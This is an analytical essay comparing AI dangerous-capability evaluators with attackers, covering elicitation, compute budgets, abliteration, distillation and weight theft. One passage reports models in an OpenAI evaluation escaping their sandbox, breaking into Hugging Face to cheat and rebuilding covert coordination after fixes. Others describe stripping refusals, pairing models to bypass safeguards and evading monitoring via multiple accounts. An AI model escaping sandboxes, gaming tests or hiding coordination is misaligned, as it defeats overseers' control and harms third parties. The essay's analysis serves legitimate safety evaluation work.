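Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the Linux kernel's security reports, wrote in March that his team had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day since the start of 2026, most of them correct (wtarreau, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*). Every day the team also received reports of the same bug from two people using the same or slightly different tools, which he said had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, reported in April that different groups were finding the same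 flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026).

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes new kernel documentation stating that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. In an earlier exchange with Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*), Torvalds had proposed a rule to treat any security bug found by AI as public. If one person can find a bug by asking a language model, the maintainers have to assume that an attacker can too.

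This is testimony from busy maintainers, and nobody in these exchanges gives an overlap rate. Taken literally, one duplicate among five to ten reports a day would be a rate of 10 to 20 per cent. That is no higher than the rates from 2017, although these duplicates appear within days. The maintainers also see only what people choose to report. An attacker with a different model or better private data may be finding flaws that never reach their list.

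Even a complete overlap would help evaluators only against attackers who search for less time than the evaluators do. Suppose both sides run the same model in the same way, and so find the 20 routes in the same order at the same speed. Attackers who stop after 1,000 hours have found nothing that evaluators with 3,000 hours missed, so their chance of holding a route unknown to the evaluators falls from 47 per cent to zero. Attackers with 10,000 hours continue from where the evaluators stopped, so their chance remains about 64 per cent.

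| Evaluators' hours | How the searches relate | Chance that attackers with 1,000 hours hold a missed route | Chance that attackers with 10,000 hours do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Independent | 47% | 64% |
| 3,000 | Same order | 0% | 64% |
| 6,000 | Independent | 3% | 5% |
| 6,000 | Same order | 0% | 5% |

(Invented inputs: 20 routes, each taking 1,000 hours to find on average.)

Using the attackers' tools is therefore a good defence against people with little time. Evaluators also need to put in more hours if they face a large group of attackers, or many small groups whose hours add up.

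### An ability that every route requires

The main objection to this is that evaluators may not have to find the routes. If every route to a harm requires a certain ability and the model lacks it, no route will work, including those nobody has thought of. Evaluators would then only have to test for that ability instead of searching for an unknown number of routes.

Anderson considered similar solutions for Brian. A single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) eliminates a class of memory errors. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson did not expect this second change soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and software companies depend on application developers.

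The saving could be large. Suppose evaluators need an average of 1,000 hours to draw out the ability, if the model has it. If they search for 3,000 hours, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, compared with the 36 per cent chance of finding all 20 routes. If they don't find it, they still can't be sure the model lacks it, but they can have missed only one thing instead of up to 20.

Someone with no technical skill who wants to break into company networks has to hand the whole job to the model, so every route requires the model to carry out a long series of steps without help. If evaluators establish that the model can never get past five steps on its own, they can rule out this kind of misuse without knowing which weaknesses the model might have exploited.

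The same result would not rule out misuse by a skilled attacker, who could plan the operation and give the model one short step at a time. The argument holds only if the attacker has to get the ability from the model, and attackers can get many abilities elsewhere. To break into a well-maintained system, for example, an attacker may be able to buy an unknown flaw instead of needing a model to discover one. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could probably find an affordable one for sale for almost any target, and the head of a testing company told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A model that cannot discover flaws might still help the buyer use one.

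Evaluators also need a reason to think that the ability is indispensable, beyond the fact that every route on their list requires it. Routes they haven't found might not require it. In the case of the unskilled attacker, the reason is that someone who can't do any of the steps needs a model that can do them all. Such a reason is much harder to find for a harm as broad as "hacking", which people can do by exploiting software, stealing passwords or deceiving staff.

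Poor elicitation would also do more harm here than in a search for separate routes, because an attacker who used a better scaffold to elicit the missing ability could open all the routes at once.

This argument is most useful while models are weak, because there is more they cannot do. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can run attacks unaided, so evaluators of a model like it can no longer assume that it will lose track partway through an attack, even when the attacker is unskilled. They have to find another ability that every attack requires and the model lacks, or go back to searching for attack routes.

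## What evaluators have, what attackers have, and how much each is worth

Someone whose version of the model never refuses gets further in an hour of searching than someone who has to work around refusals, and a large computing budget can replace many hours of searching. As long as the developer keeps the model's weights private, evaluators have some of these advantages and attackers have others. Researchers have measured how much a few of them help, mostly in hacking.

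### What evaluators can do with a closed model

Evaluators usually get the model first. If they find a danger before release, the developer can hold the model back so that attackers never get to use it. Outside evaluators don't control how long their early access lasts, though, and some get only a few days of capped use, which may be less than a large customer gets after release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

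Evaluators with a helpful-only version don't have to get past refusals, which can greatly lower a score. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models refused and that several strong models willing to answer agreed on. When asked these questions directly, GPT-5 got about 1 per cent right, mostly because it refused. An evaluator with only the public version might have concluded that GPT-5 knew almost nothing about the subject. The example is extreme because the questions were chosen for being refused, but such questions also matter most in a misuse evaluation.

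Evaluators who can fine-tune the model may draw out more ability, as OpenAI tried to do with its open-weight model gpt-oss. They may not need much data. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 33 of its own successful solutions to hacking exercises, and it did better on exercises it had not seen. Fine-tuning can also hide ability. When Wei and colleagues doubled the amount of training, the model's solutions became less varied, and it gained less from repeated tries.

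Developers can also hire specialists and ask governments what attackers know. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation design separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, with help from the national laboratories and the departments responsible for defence, energy and health. Outsiders can't easily measure the benefit, because a public report can't describe the secret knowledge used in a test. Expertise in elicitation may also be less durable than other kinds. AISI has called elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks, so a team that has learned to elicit one model's abilities may have to start again with the next.

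After release, the developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it. If customers find a better way to elicit an ability, the developer can copy it and repeat the tests. Checking each request separately is a poor way to catch misuse, because a harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Brown and colleagues found that monitoring a customer's whole series of requests was more promising, although an attacker can try to evade it by switching accounts. Outside evaluators can't do any of this without the developer's records.

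### What computation buys

The best measurements concern computation. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and Irregular each tested models on a set of private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

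The effect looks larger when AISI measures it by the length of task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the longest hacking task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Evaluators who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated the length by a factor of about seven. They would also have underestimated how quickly the danger was growing, because the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

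Even these figures probably understate what a determined user could achieve. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used deliberately simple techniques, such as summarising earlier work when the model's context window filled up and letting it submit another answer after a wrong one. The paper presents its results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

The results apply less clearly outside hacking. Larger budgets also helped with mathematics and programming, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work. A model trying to break into a computer gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, whereas a mistake in a biology protocol may not show up until after days of lab work.

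AISI's researchers argue that results at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at small budgets show what attackers with fewer resources could do. But many amateurs could afford the large budgets in these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI also expects the price per token to keep falling, so poor attackers may later be able to afford abilities that only rich ones could when a model came out, even if the model hasn't changed.

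An evaluator spends more than an attacker because the evaluator has to test many tasks, several times each, while an attacker pays only for the target he wants. AISI's researchers used 71 hacking exercises with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts per model. At $10 an attempt, that comes to about $3,550, which a government institute can afford. But AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens for a task that would take a person a week. At the same price per token, one attempt at such a task would cost at least $200, and five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost at least $71,000 per model.

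### What developers report about their own efforts

Appendix 3.2 of the European code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both relevant attackers and the way the developers expect people to use the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, suitable means include more computation, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Elsewhere in the code, signatories recognise that they should take account of the computing resources available when people run the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. Given AISI's results, a hacking test that stops at 2.5 million tokens would not match even an amateur with $10 to spend.

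The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in another way. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the relevant obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, access models and recall them.

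Developers varied widely in what they disclosed in 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and improving its prompts after studying the model's failures. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. It also said it used helpful-only versions, scaffolding and special prompts where relevant, but did not say in which tests. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute's entry for the company lists no helpful-only version. The institute's entry for each of the other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is "Not Mentioned".

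A developer may have done work it doesn't mention, but outsiders can't give it credit for that. Repeated attempts are also only one way to get better results from a model. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed earlier hacking tests, including those for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found that developers had let models try each task many times but had not reported using three other methods, all of which attackers can use cheaply: improving the prompt between tries, training the model on its own successes, and reworking the scaffold.

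### Thirty-six dollars' worth of improvement

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without help from experts or a stronger model. They combined an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with an existing scaffold and ran the agent on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58 per cent at the first attempt. They then compared five ways of using eight hours on a single high-end chip, which cost less than $36, to improve it. The best raised the score by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, which would take it above 80 per cent.

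Part of that gain came from extra tries, since the starting score allowed only one. But revising the prompt after each failure worked better than trying again with the same prompt, so a test that only repeats the same prompt still underestimates the attacker. The exercises were easy and the model is now old, so the exact figure is a poor guide to current systems. The low price matters more, because almost any attacker could afford this kind of improvement.

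Almost any evaluator could also spend $36 to find out in advance what an attacker would gain. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. When evaluators don't do this, attackers have an advantage that the evaluators could have prevented.

Four of the five methods don't change the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model could use them too, unless the developer's safeguards blocked them.

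### Numbers, time and other models

Attackers' other advantages, such as their numbers, are harder for evaluators to copy. Suppose a model completes some attack only once in 1,000 attempts. A team that tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a success. If 3,000 attackers each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent, even if none of them is more skilled than the team.

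This advantage is largest when failed attempts have no consequences. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that change when attacked. Even a very low success rate can be dangerous when the target can be reset, because an attacker with a copy of a program on his own machine can try to break it as often as he likes. But if he guesses passwords on a live account, a few failures may lock it and alert its owner. For targets like this, evaluators should focus most on how often the model succeeds at the first attempt.

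Attackers can also wait for better tools. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent because of Google's better scaffold and extra attempts. OpenAI had not published the model's weights, so keeping weights secret does not prevent such gains. Barnett and Thiergart also cite 2023 research by Davidson and others in which improvements made after training let models perform as well as much larger ones.

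These examples come from older models, and clever scaffolds may matter less in future. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may train models to act as agents that need less outside help, though they call this prediction very uncertain. If they are right, evaluators will lose less by using an ordinary scaffold. But AISI finds that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computation, so evaluators who spend less on scaffolds may have to spend more on tokens.

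Attackers can use several models at once, while an evaluation usually covers one. Brown and colleagues tested whether someone could get more harmful help by combining a strong model that has safeguards with a weak model that has none than by using either alone. On their 50 biology questions, the weak model did little better than guessing, and GPT-5, the strong model, answered about 1 per cent correctly when asked directly. Together, the two models answered about half correctly. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from causing harm, but the result means that the risk from a model depends partly on which other models are available.

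Even an attacker who doesn't combine models on a single task can choose the best model for each task. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tests. An attacker with access to both can use the older model for those tasks. Evaluators who want to match this would have to test a new model alongside the models already on the market, and repeat the tests when a competitor releases another.

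### Attackers don't have to test safely

Evaluators must avoid causing the harm they are testing for, and in July 2026 OpenAI failed to. During an internal hacking evaluation, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline described by CSIS, there had been warnings weeks earlier, when models in training that had accidentally been given impossible tasks used shared computer systems to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their means of communication.

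CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or military systems, and that after these failures evaluators should not try to make them do so. Stricter isolation makes a test less like a real attack. An attacker's model can look up a target's employees, download a newly published tool or break into one company through its supplier, but a model cut off from the internet can't. Evaluators can build imitations, as AISI has done with its simulated networks, but someone has to think of each feature and pay for it.

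Some features are very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At the prices he quoted, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One leading AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would remove the isolation that failed in July instead of strengthening it.

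The same prices suggest how hard an attacker might try. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and a model finds a valuable flaw once in 5,000 attempts, the cost per success is $50,000, about the price of buying such a flaw. An evaluator who made five attempts would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing the model succeed. Attempts to find new flaws in well-defended software may cost far more than $10, but as long as a success is worth tens of thousands of dollars, attackers have a reason to accept success rates so low that evaluators would record them as zero.

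### A trial overtaken by new models

Some evaluations take so long that the models change before the results appear. The clearest case is the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cites, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

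Four people with the models completed the three central tasks, as did five people without them. Those with the models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 per cent range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and a factor below 1 would mean that the models lowered the chance of success.

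The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but only 7 per cent did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Someone who had put the probability of an effect that large at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 40 per cent after the non-significant result. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

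The participants were also not very good at elicitation. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, even though much of the work depended on judging what cells looked like. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial is therefore a reasonable test of what ordinary novices would have done in 2025, but not of what a more skilled user could have done. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

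The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic, whose Opus 4 was among the strongest models available when the trial began, had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only two weeks before the trial ended, so participants barely used it. An attacker can switch to a new model, but evaluators who wanted to know whether the result still held would have had to repeat a trial in which participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

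Slow laboratory work holds attackers back too. A novice who starts today still has to learn to keep cells alive, and most of the participants did not complete the central tasks in eight weeks, with or without a model. Time therefore favours attackers less in biology than in hacking, but evaluators' knowledge goes out of date in both fields.

### An amateur, a group and a state

How these advantages balance out depends on the attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder. A model may add some of the missing rungs, such as technical knowledge, but not others, such as a laboratory or a stock of uranium. The same model can therefore be dangerous in one attacker's hands but not in another's. The table compares three attackers with a well-funded team of evaluators, assuming that the weights stay secret.

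| | Lone amateur | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at eliciting the model | Usually less than the evaluators' | May equal the evaluators' in its own field | May exceed the evaluators', and is secret |
| Computation | A few long attempts | Thousands of long attempts | Probably more than the evaluators have |
| Unpublished flaws | Too expensive to buy | Can buy several | Finds its own or outbids others |
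| Evaluators' advantage | Large at first, then shrinking | Depends on budget and monitoring | Hard to establish |

Evaluators have better access and more skill than a lone amateur. The biology trial partly supports the difference in skill, since its novices struggled to get useful answers from models that experts find helpful. Money gives evaluators less of an advantage than it used to, because an amateur can afford the $10 attempts that AISI's tests show to be worth making. An amateur can also download a good scaffold once somebody publishes it, so the evaluators' lead shrinks unless they keep up with published scaffolds. And if thousands of amateurs are trying, evaluators have to worry about the luckiest of them.

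An organised group comes much closer. The European code gives the example of ten professionals with €1 million. They could spend a tenth of the money on computation, which would buy roughly 10,000 long attempts at AISI's average price. With the remaining money, they could buy several unpublished flaws, then use the model for the rest of the attack. Evaluators would then have to measure how much the model helps people who already have a way in, which is harder than testing whether it can break in by itself.

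The evaluators' main advantages over such a group are the helpful-only version of the model and the right to fine-tune it. If the group uses the developer's servers, 10,000 hacking attempts may also attract attention, although the group can spread them over many accounts. If a developer monitors its customers poorly, or gives its evaluators only a week and a small budget, its evaluators could easily be weaker than the group they are meant to represent.

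Evaluators can't make the comparison properly for a state, because its abilities are secret. A model may add little to what a state already has, or it may supply the few things the state lacks. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower the technical barriers to nuclear weapons for countries that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors, while doing nothing comparable for an individual. A test on novices would not reveal that kind of uplift, and a test on experts would reveal it only if the experts knew what the state's programme was missing.

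Evaluators still have one clear advantage over a state that is merely a customer, because they can alter the model. It is also the advantage they are most likely to lose, since Barnett and Thiergart report that experts believe a determined state could steal the weights of the leading models.

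## Why public or stolen weights put attackers on the evaluators' footing

A state that steals a model's weights can, unlike a customer, do to the model whatever the evaluators did. So can anyone who downloads published weights. In that sense, Barnett and Thiergart are right that attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. But evaluators may still have more expertise, more computation and an earlier start.

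### What attackers gain with the weights

Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune the model for a dangerous task, and Wei and colleagues found that they may not need much data to do it.

Attackers can also make their own helpful-only model. The usual method, abliteration, alters the weights so the model stops refusing. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, says every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, returns more than 8,000 results, so most attackers don't have to learn the method. Abliteration can make a model less capable, so evaluators keep a small lead if they have a better helpful-only version.

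The developer's filters and monitoring are separate programs on its own servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release with extra classifiers to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well, and tests of Fable 5's classifiers wouldn't measure what the thief could do. More generally, Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that once other organisations hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

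The developer also can't see what people do with their own copies. Anthropic (2026) describes hacking operations that used its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It says it disrupted each one, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers. The developer of an open-weight model learns only from misuse that somebody reports or publishes.

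Developers can do little about existing copies of a model once its weights are public. Mindgard took a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to abandon its restrictions and produce instructions for weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot but received no reply. Moonshot could fix the version on its own servers and train the next model better, but neither would change the copies people have already downloaded.

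A variation on the earlier example of 20 routes to harm shows how much access can matter. Suppose that evaluators search for 3,000 hours, and that refusals, account bans and the lack of fine-tuning waste nine-tenths of an attacker's time on a closed model. Attackers who search for 1,000 hours then achieve only what they could in 100 hours with the weights, and have about a 9 per cent chance of finding a route that the evaluators missed. If they have the weights for the same 1,000 hours, the chance rises to 47 per cent, even though the evaluation is unchanged.

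Attackers with the weights can also keep searching indefinitely. In the earlier example, there was a 35 per cent chance that attackers who searched for 10,000 hours would find the harder, twenty-first route and evaluators would not. Suppose those hours take the attackers a year. The chance stays at 35 per cent if the developer then withdraws a closed model, but rises to 52 per cent if the weights are public and the attackers search for three years in all.

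### What evaluators keep

The developer of an open-weight model decides when to publish it, so evaluators can still test it first. This head start is probably the most valuable advantage they have left, but it ends when the model is published.

Evaluators may also know more than the attackers about subjects such as virology or power station control systems. Having the weights doesn't give an attacker that knowledge. Specialists can write better training examples for a dangerous task and recognise a wrong answer that an amateur would believe.

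Evaluators can also keep an advantage in computing power. Customers of a closed model pay for tokens and use the developer's chips, but someone with the weights has to find their own. The largest models need more chips than most individuals own. Attackers can rent them, so the need for chips holds back amateurs more than criminal groups and hardly affects states.

Losing exclusive access to the weights matters most when the attackers are organised groups or states, because the ability to alter the model was the evaluators' main advantage over them. A well-funded evaluation team can still outdo a lone amateur who has the weights, at least when it finishes testing.

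### Methods that improve after the test

Even a large lead on that day may not last because, as Clymer argues in his essay for Redwood Research, no team can do the work of the whole machine-learning research community. Most researchers don't want to help terrorists, but they publish better scaffolds and training methods that terrorists can use. An open-weight model can therefore become much more dangerous even though its weights stay the same.

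Clymer suggests that developers forecast how much elicitation will improve, in addition to repeating the tests. If a developer repeats its tests, each test has to support a safety claim only until the next test.

Suppose evaluators test a closed model in January with the best published scaffolds, and it fails to complete an attack on a company's network. In April someone publishes a better scaffold. The evaluators try it, and the model completes the attack. The developer can block similar requests, restrict the model to vetted customers or shut it down. By then attackers may have had the new scaffold for several weeks, depending on how quickly the evaluators and the developer acted, but they lose access to the model.

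If the developer had published the weights in January, evaluators could still run the April test, get the same result and warn companies about the attack. But the developer could not switch off an attacker's copy or add a filter to it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations that run open-weight models to use filters and access limits that they can update quickly, because retrained weights may come too late to stop a new threat. These measures help an organisation control its own copy, but an attacker has no reason to adopt them.

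That leaves only the forecast, which the developer has to make before publication. It has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests twentyfold.

The forecast has to cover only the time until attackers can easily get a better model, because after that, improvements to the old one add little to the danger. That may be soon, but the developer can't be sure when. Other companies may keep their stronger models closed because those models are dangerous, and the old model may remain the best one that attackers can run without supervision.

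Repeating the tests doesn't solve the problem of stolen weights either. The developer can restrict its own service after a bad result, but the thief can try each new method on a copy that the developer doesn't control.

### How theft differs from release

| | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the model | Anyone who can run it | The thief and anyone the thief gives it to |
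| Does the developer know? | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Version obtained | Usually one with refusal training | Possibly a helpful-only or unreleased one |
| Testing beforehand | As much as the developer allows | Possibly none |
| Can defenders study it? | Yes | Only if they have access to the original |

Publishing a model's weights gives them to far more people than theft does, but the developer can plan for it. Evaluators know that attackers will be able to alter the model, and can test it accordingly. After an undetected theft, the developer may keep relying on an evaluation that assumed nobody else had the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite a suggestion that thieves may already have taken the weights of some leading models.

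A developer can overlook a serious security failure for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers for contractors also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed. But if an accidental failure can go unnoticed for eleven months, a theft by people trying to hide it could too.

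A thief may also get a more dangerous version than the public has. A thief who took a helpful-only model would start where the evaluators started. Some companies also have models they never release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes "Model 2", which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally. If someone stole it, defenders outside Anthropic could face attacks from a model they had never been able to study.

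Unauthorised access is much easier to end when the weights stay on the developer's servers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off.

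Two well-known leaks came from people outside the developers who had legitimate access to the weights. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Both developers found out because the copies appeared in public, whereas a spy would probably keep a copy secret.

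### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on many of its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic considers an attack successful if somebody obtains about 10,000 or more transcripts without authorisation and uses them to make another model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. The copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

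Distillation is only a partial route because the second model learns from what the first one writes, and the developer can limit that. Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning before users see it, and in Fable 5 it also paraphrases much of the text the model writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning other models on transcripts, as an attacker would. The defences clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. According to rud.is, Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

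This experiment suggests that evaluators could estimate the danger by training a copy from the transcripts an attacker might collect, then testing the copy for misuse. The result would depend on the model they started with, and a state might have a better one.

### How well developers protect their weights

Someone who wants to steal the weights has to defeat the developer's security. RAND has proposed five security levels for developers, according to the strongest attackers they could probably stop:

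1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal organisations and insiders.
4. The ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies.
5. The highest-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

At level 3, a developer could probably stop a criminal gang but not a capable intelligence service. When RAND wrote its report, it thought level 5 was not yet possible and would require help from national security agencies.

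On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and are far below the level they would need against China. OpenAI responded that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

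The exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic has itself acknowledged the weakness against states. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 security standard (a level on its own scale, not RAND's) covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop such attackers. It knows its own defences well and has little reason to understate them publicly, but it is less well placed to judge those of its competitors.

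The standard has also become narrower. It originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Yet Anthropic later recommended RAND's security level 4 for the whole industry, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so it is recommending more protection than it says it can provide.

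Anthropic lists ten protective measures in the August report. They include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how much data can leave the network, which slows the copying of files as large as a model's weights. But rud.is points out that Anthropic has hidden its caveats about six of the ten from the public, without revealing which six. This may deny useful information to attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the measures work.

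Rosen says that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can reach, all of which could slow their work on new models. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computing centres whose security varies and thinks that attackers' skills may improve faster than its defences. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make other ways of exploiting a model harder, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

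Evaluators at these companies should therefore not count exclusive access as an advantage over a capable state. A developer that wants to claim a state could not misuse its model should test the model as if the state already had the weights. Developers can still rely on closed access for claims about amateurs or ordinary criminals, if the security works as intended.

### Would a state that can steal a model need it?

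A state that can break into a leading AI company already has excellent hackers, so it might gain little from a model that can hack. Barnett and Thiergart answer that the state might still want the model to automate attacks, save money or do something new.

Some evidence suggests that states want the automation. In *AI as Cyberattacker*, Schneier quotes Anthropic's account of a hacking operation it detected in September 2025. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* says that AI agents carried out up to 90 per cent of the attack on their own.

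If people have to do only a tenth of the work, the same staff could run up to ten times as many operations. The gain would be smaller if they had to correct the model's mistakes or if the remaining tenth was the hardest part. But even a state with expert hackers has a limited number of them, so saving their time would still help. The group used a closed model, and Anthropic caught them. With their own copy of the weights, they could have used the model without Anthropic watching.

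A model might also provide something that a state's experts cannot. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A state might want the weights to make similar discoveries, but it might find it easier to steal the results, so the warning doesn't prove that a state would target the model itself.

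The objection is stronger where the state lacks materials rather than labour or knowledge. The state also has less reason to steal the weights if doing so uses up software flaws it could have exploited elsewhere, or if a free open-weight model is good enough for the job.

But a state may steal a model for commercial reasons, since that could save it the billions of dollars needed to develop one. Once it has the weights, it can also use them for attacks that would not have justified the theft. Other attackers may use them too if the state shares its copy or loses control of it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals, so people who could never have stolen the weights may gain the most from them. States have lost control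 of hacking tools before. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the National Security Agency, and within weeks other attackers had used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

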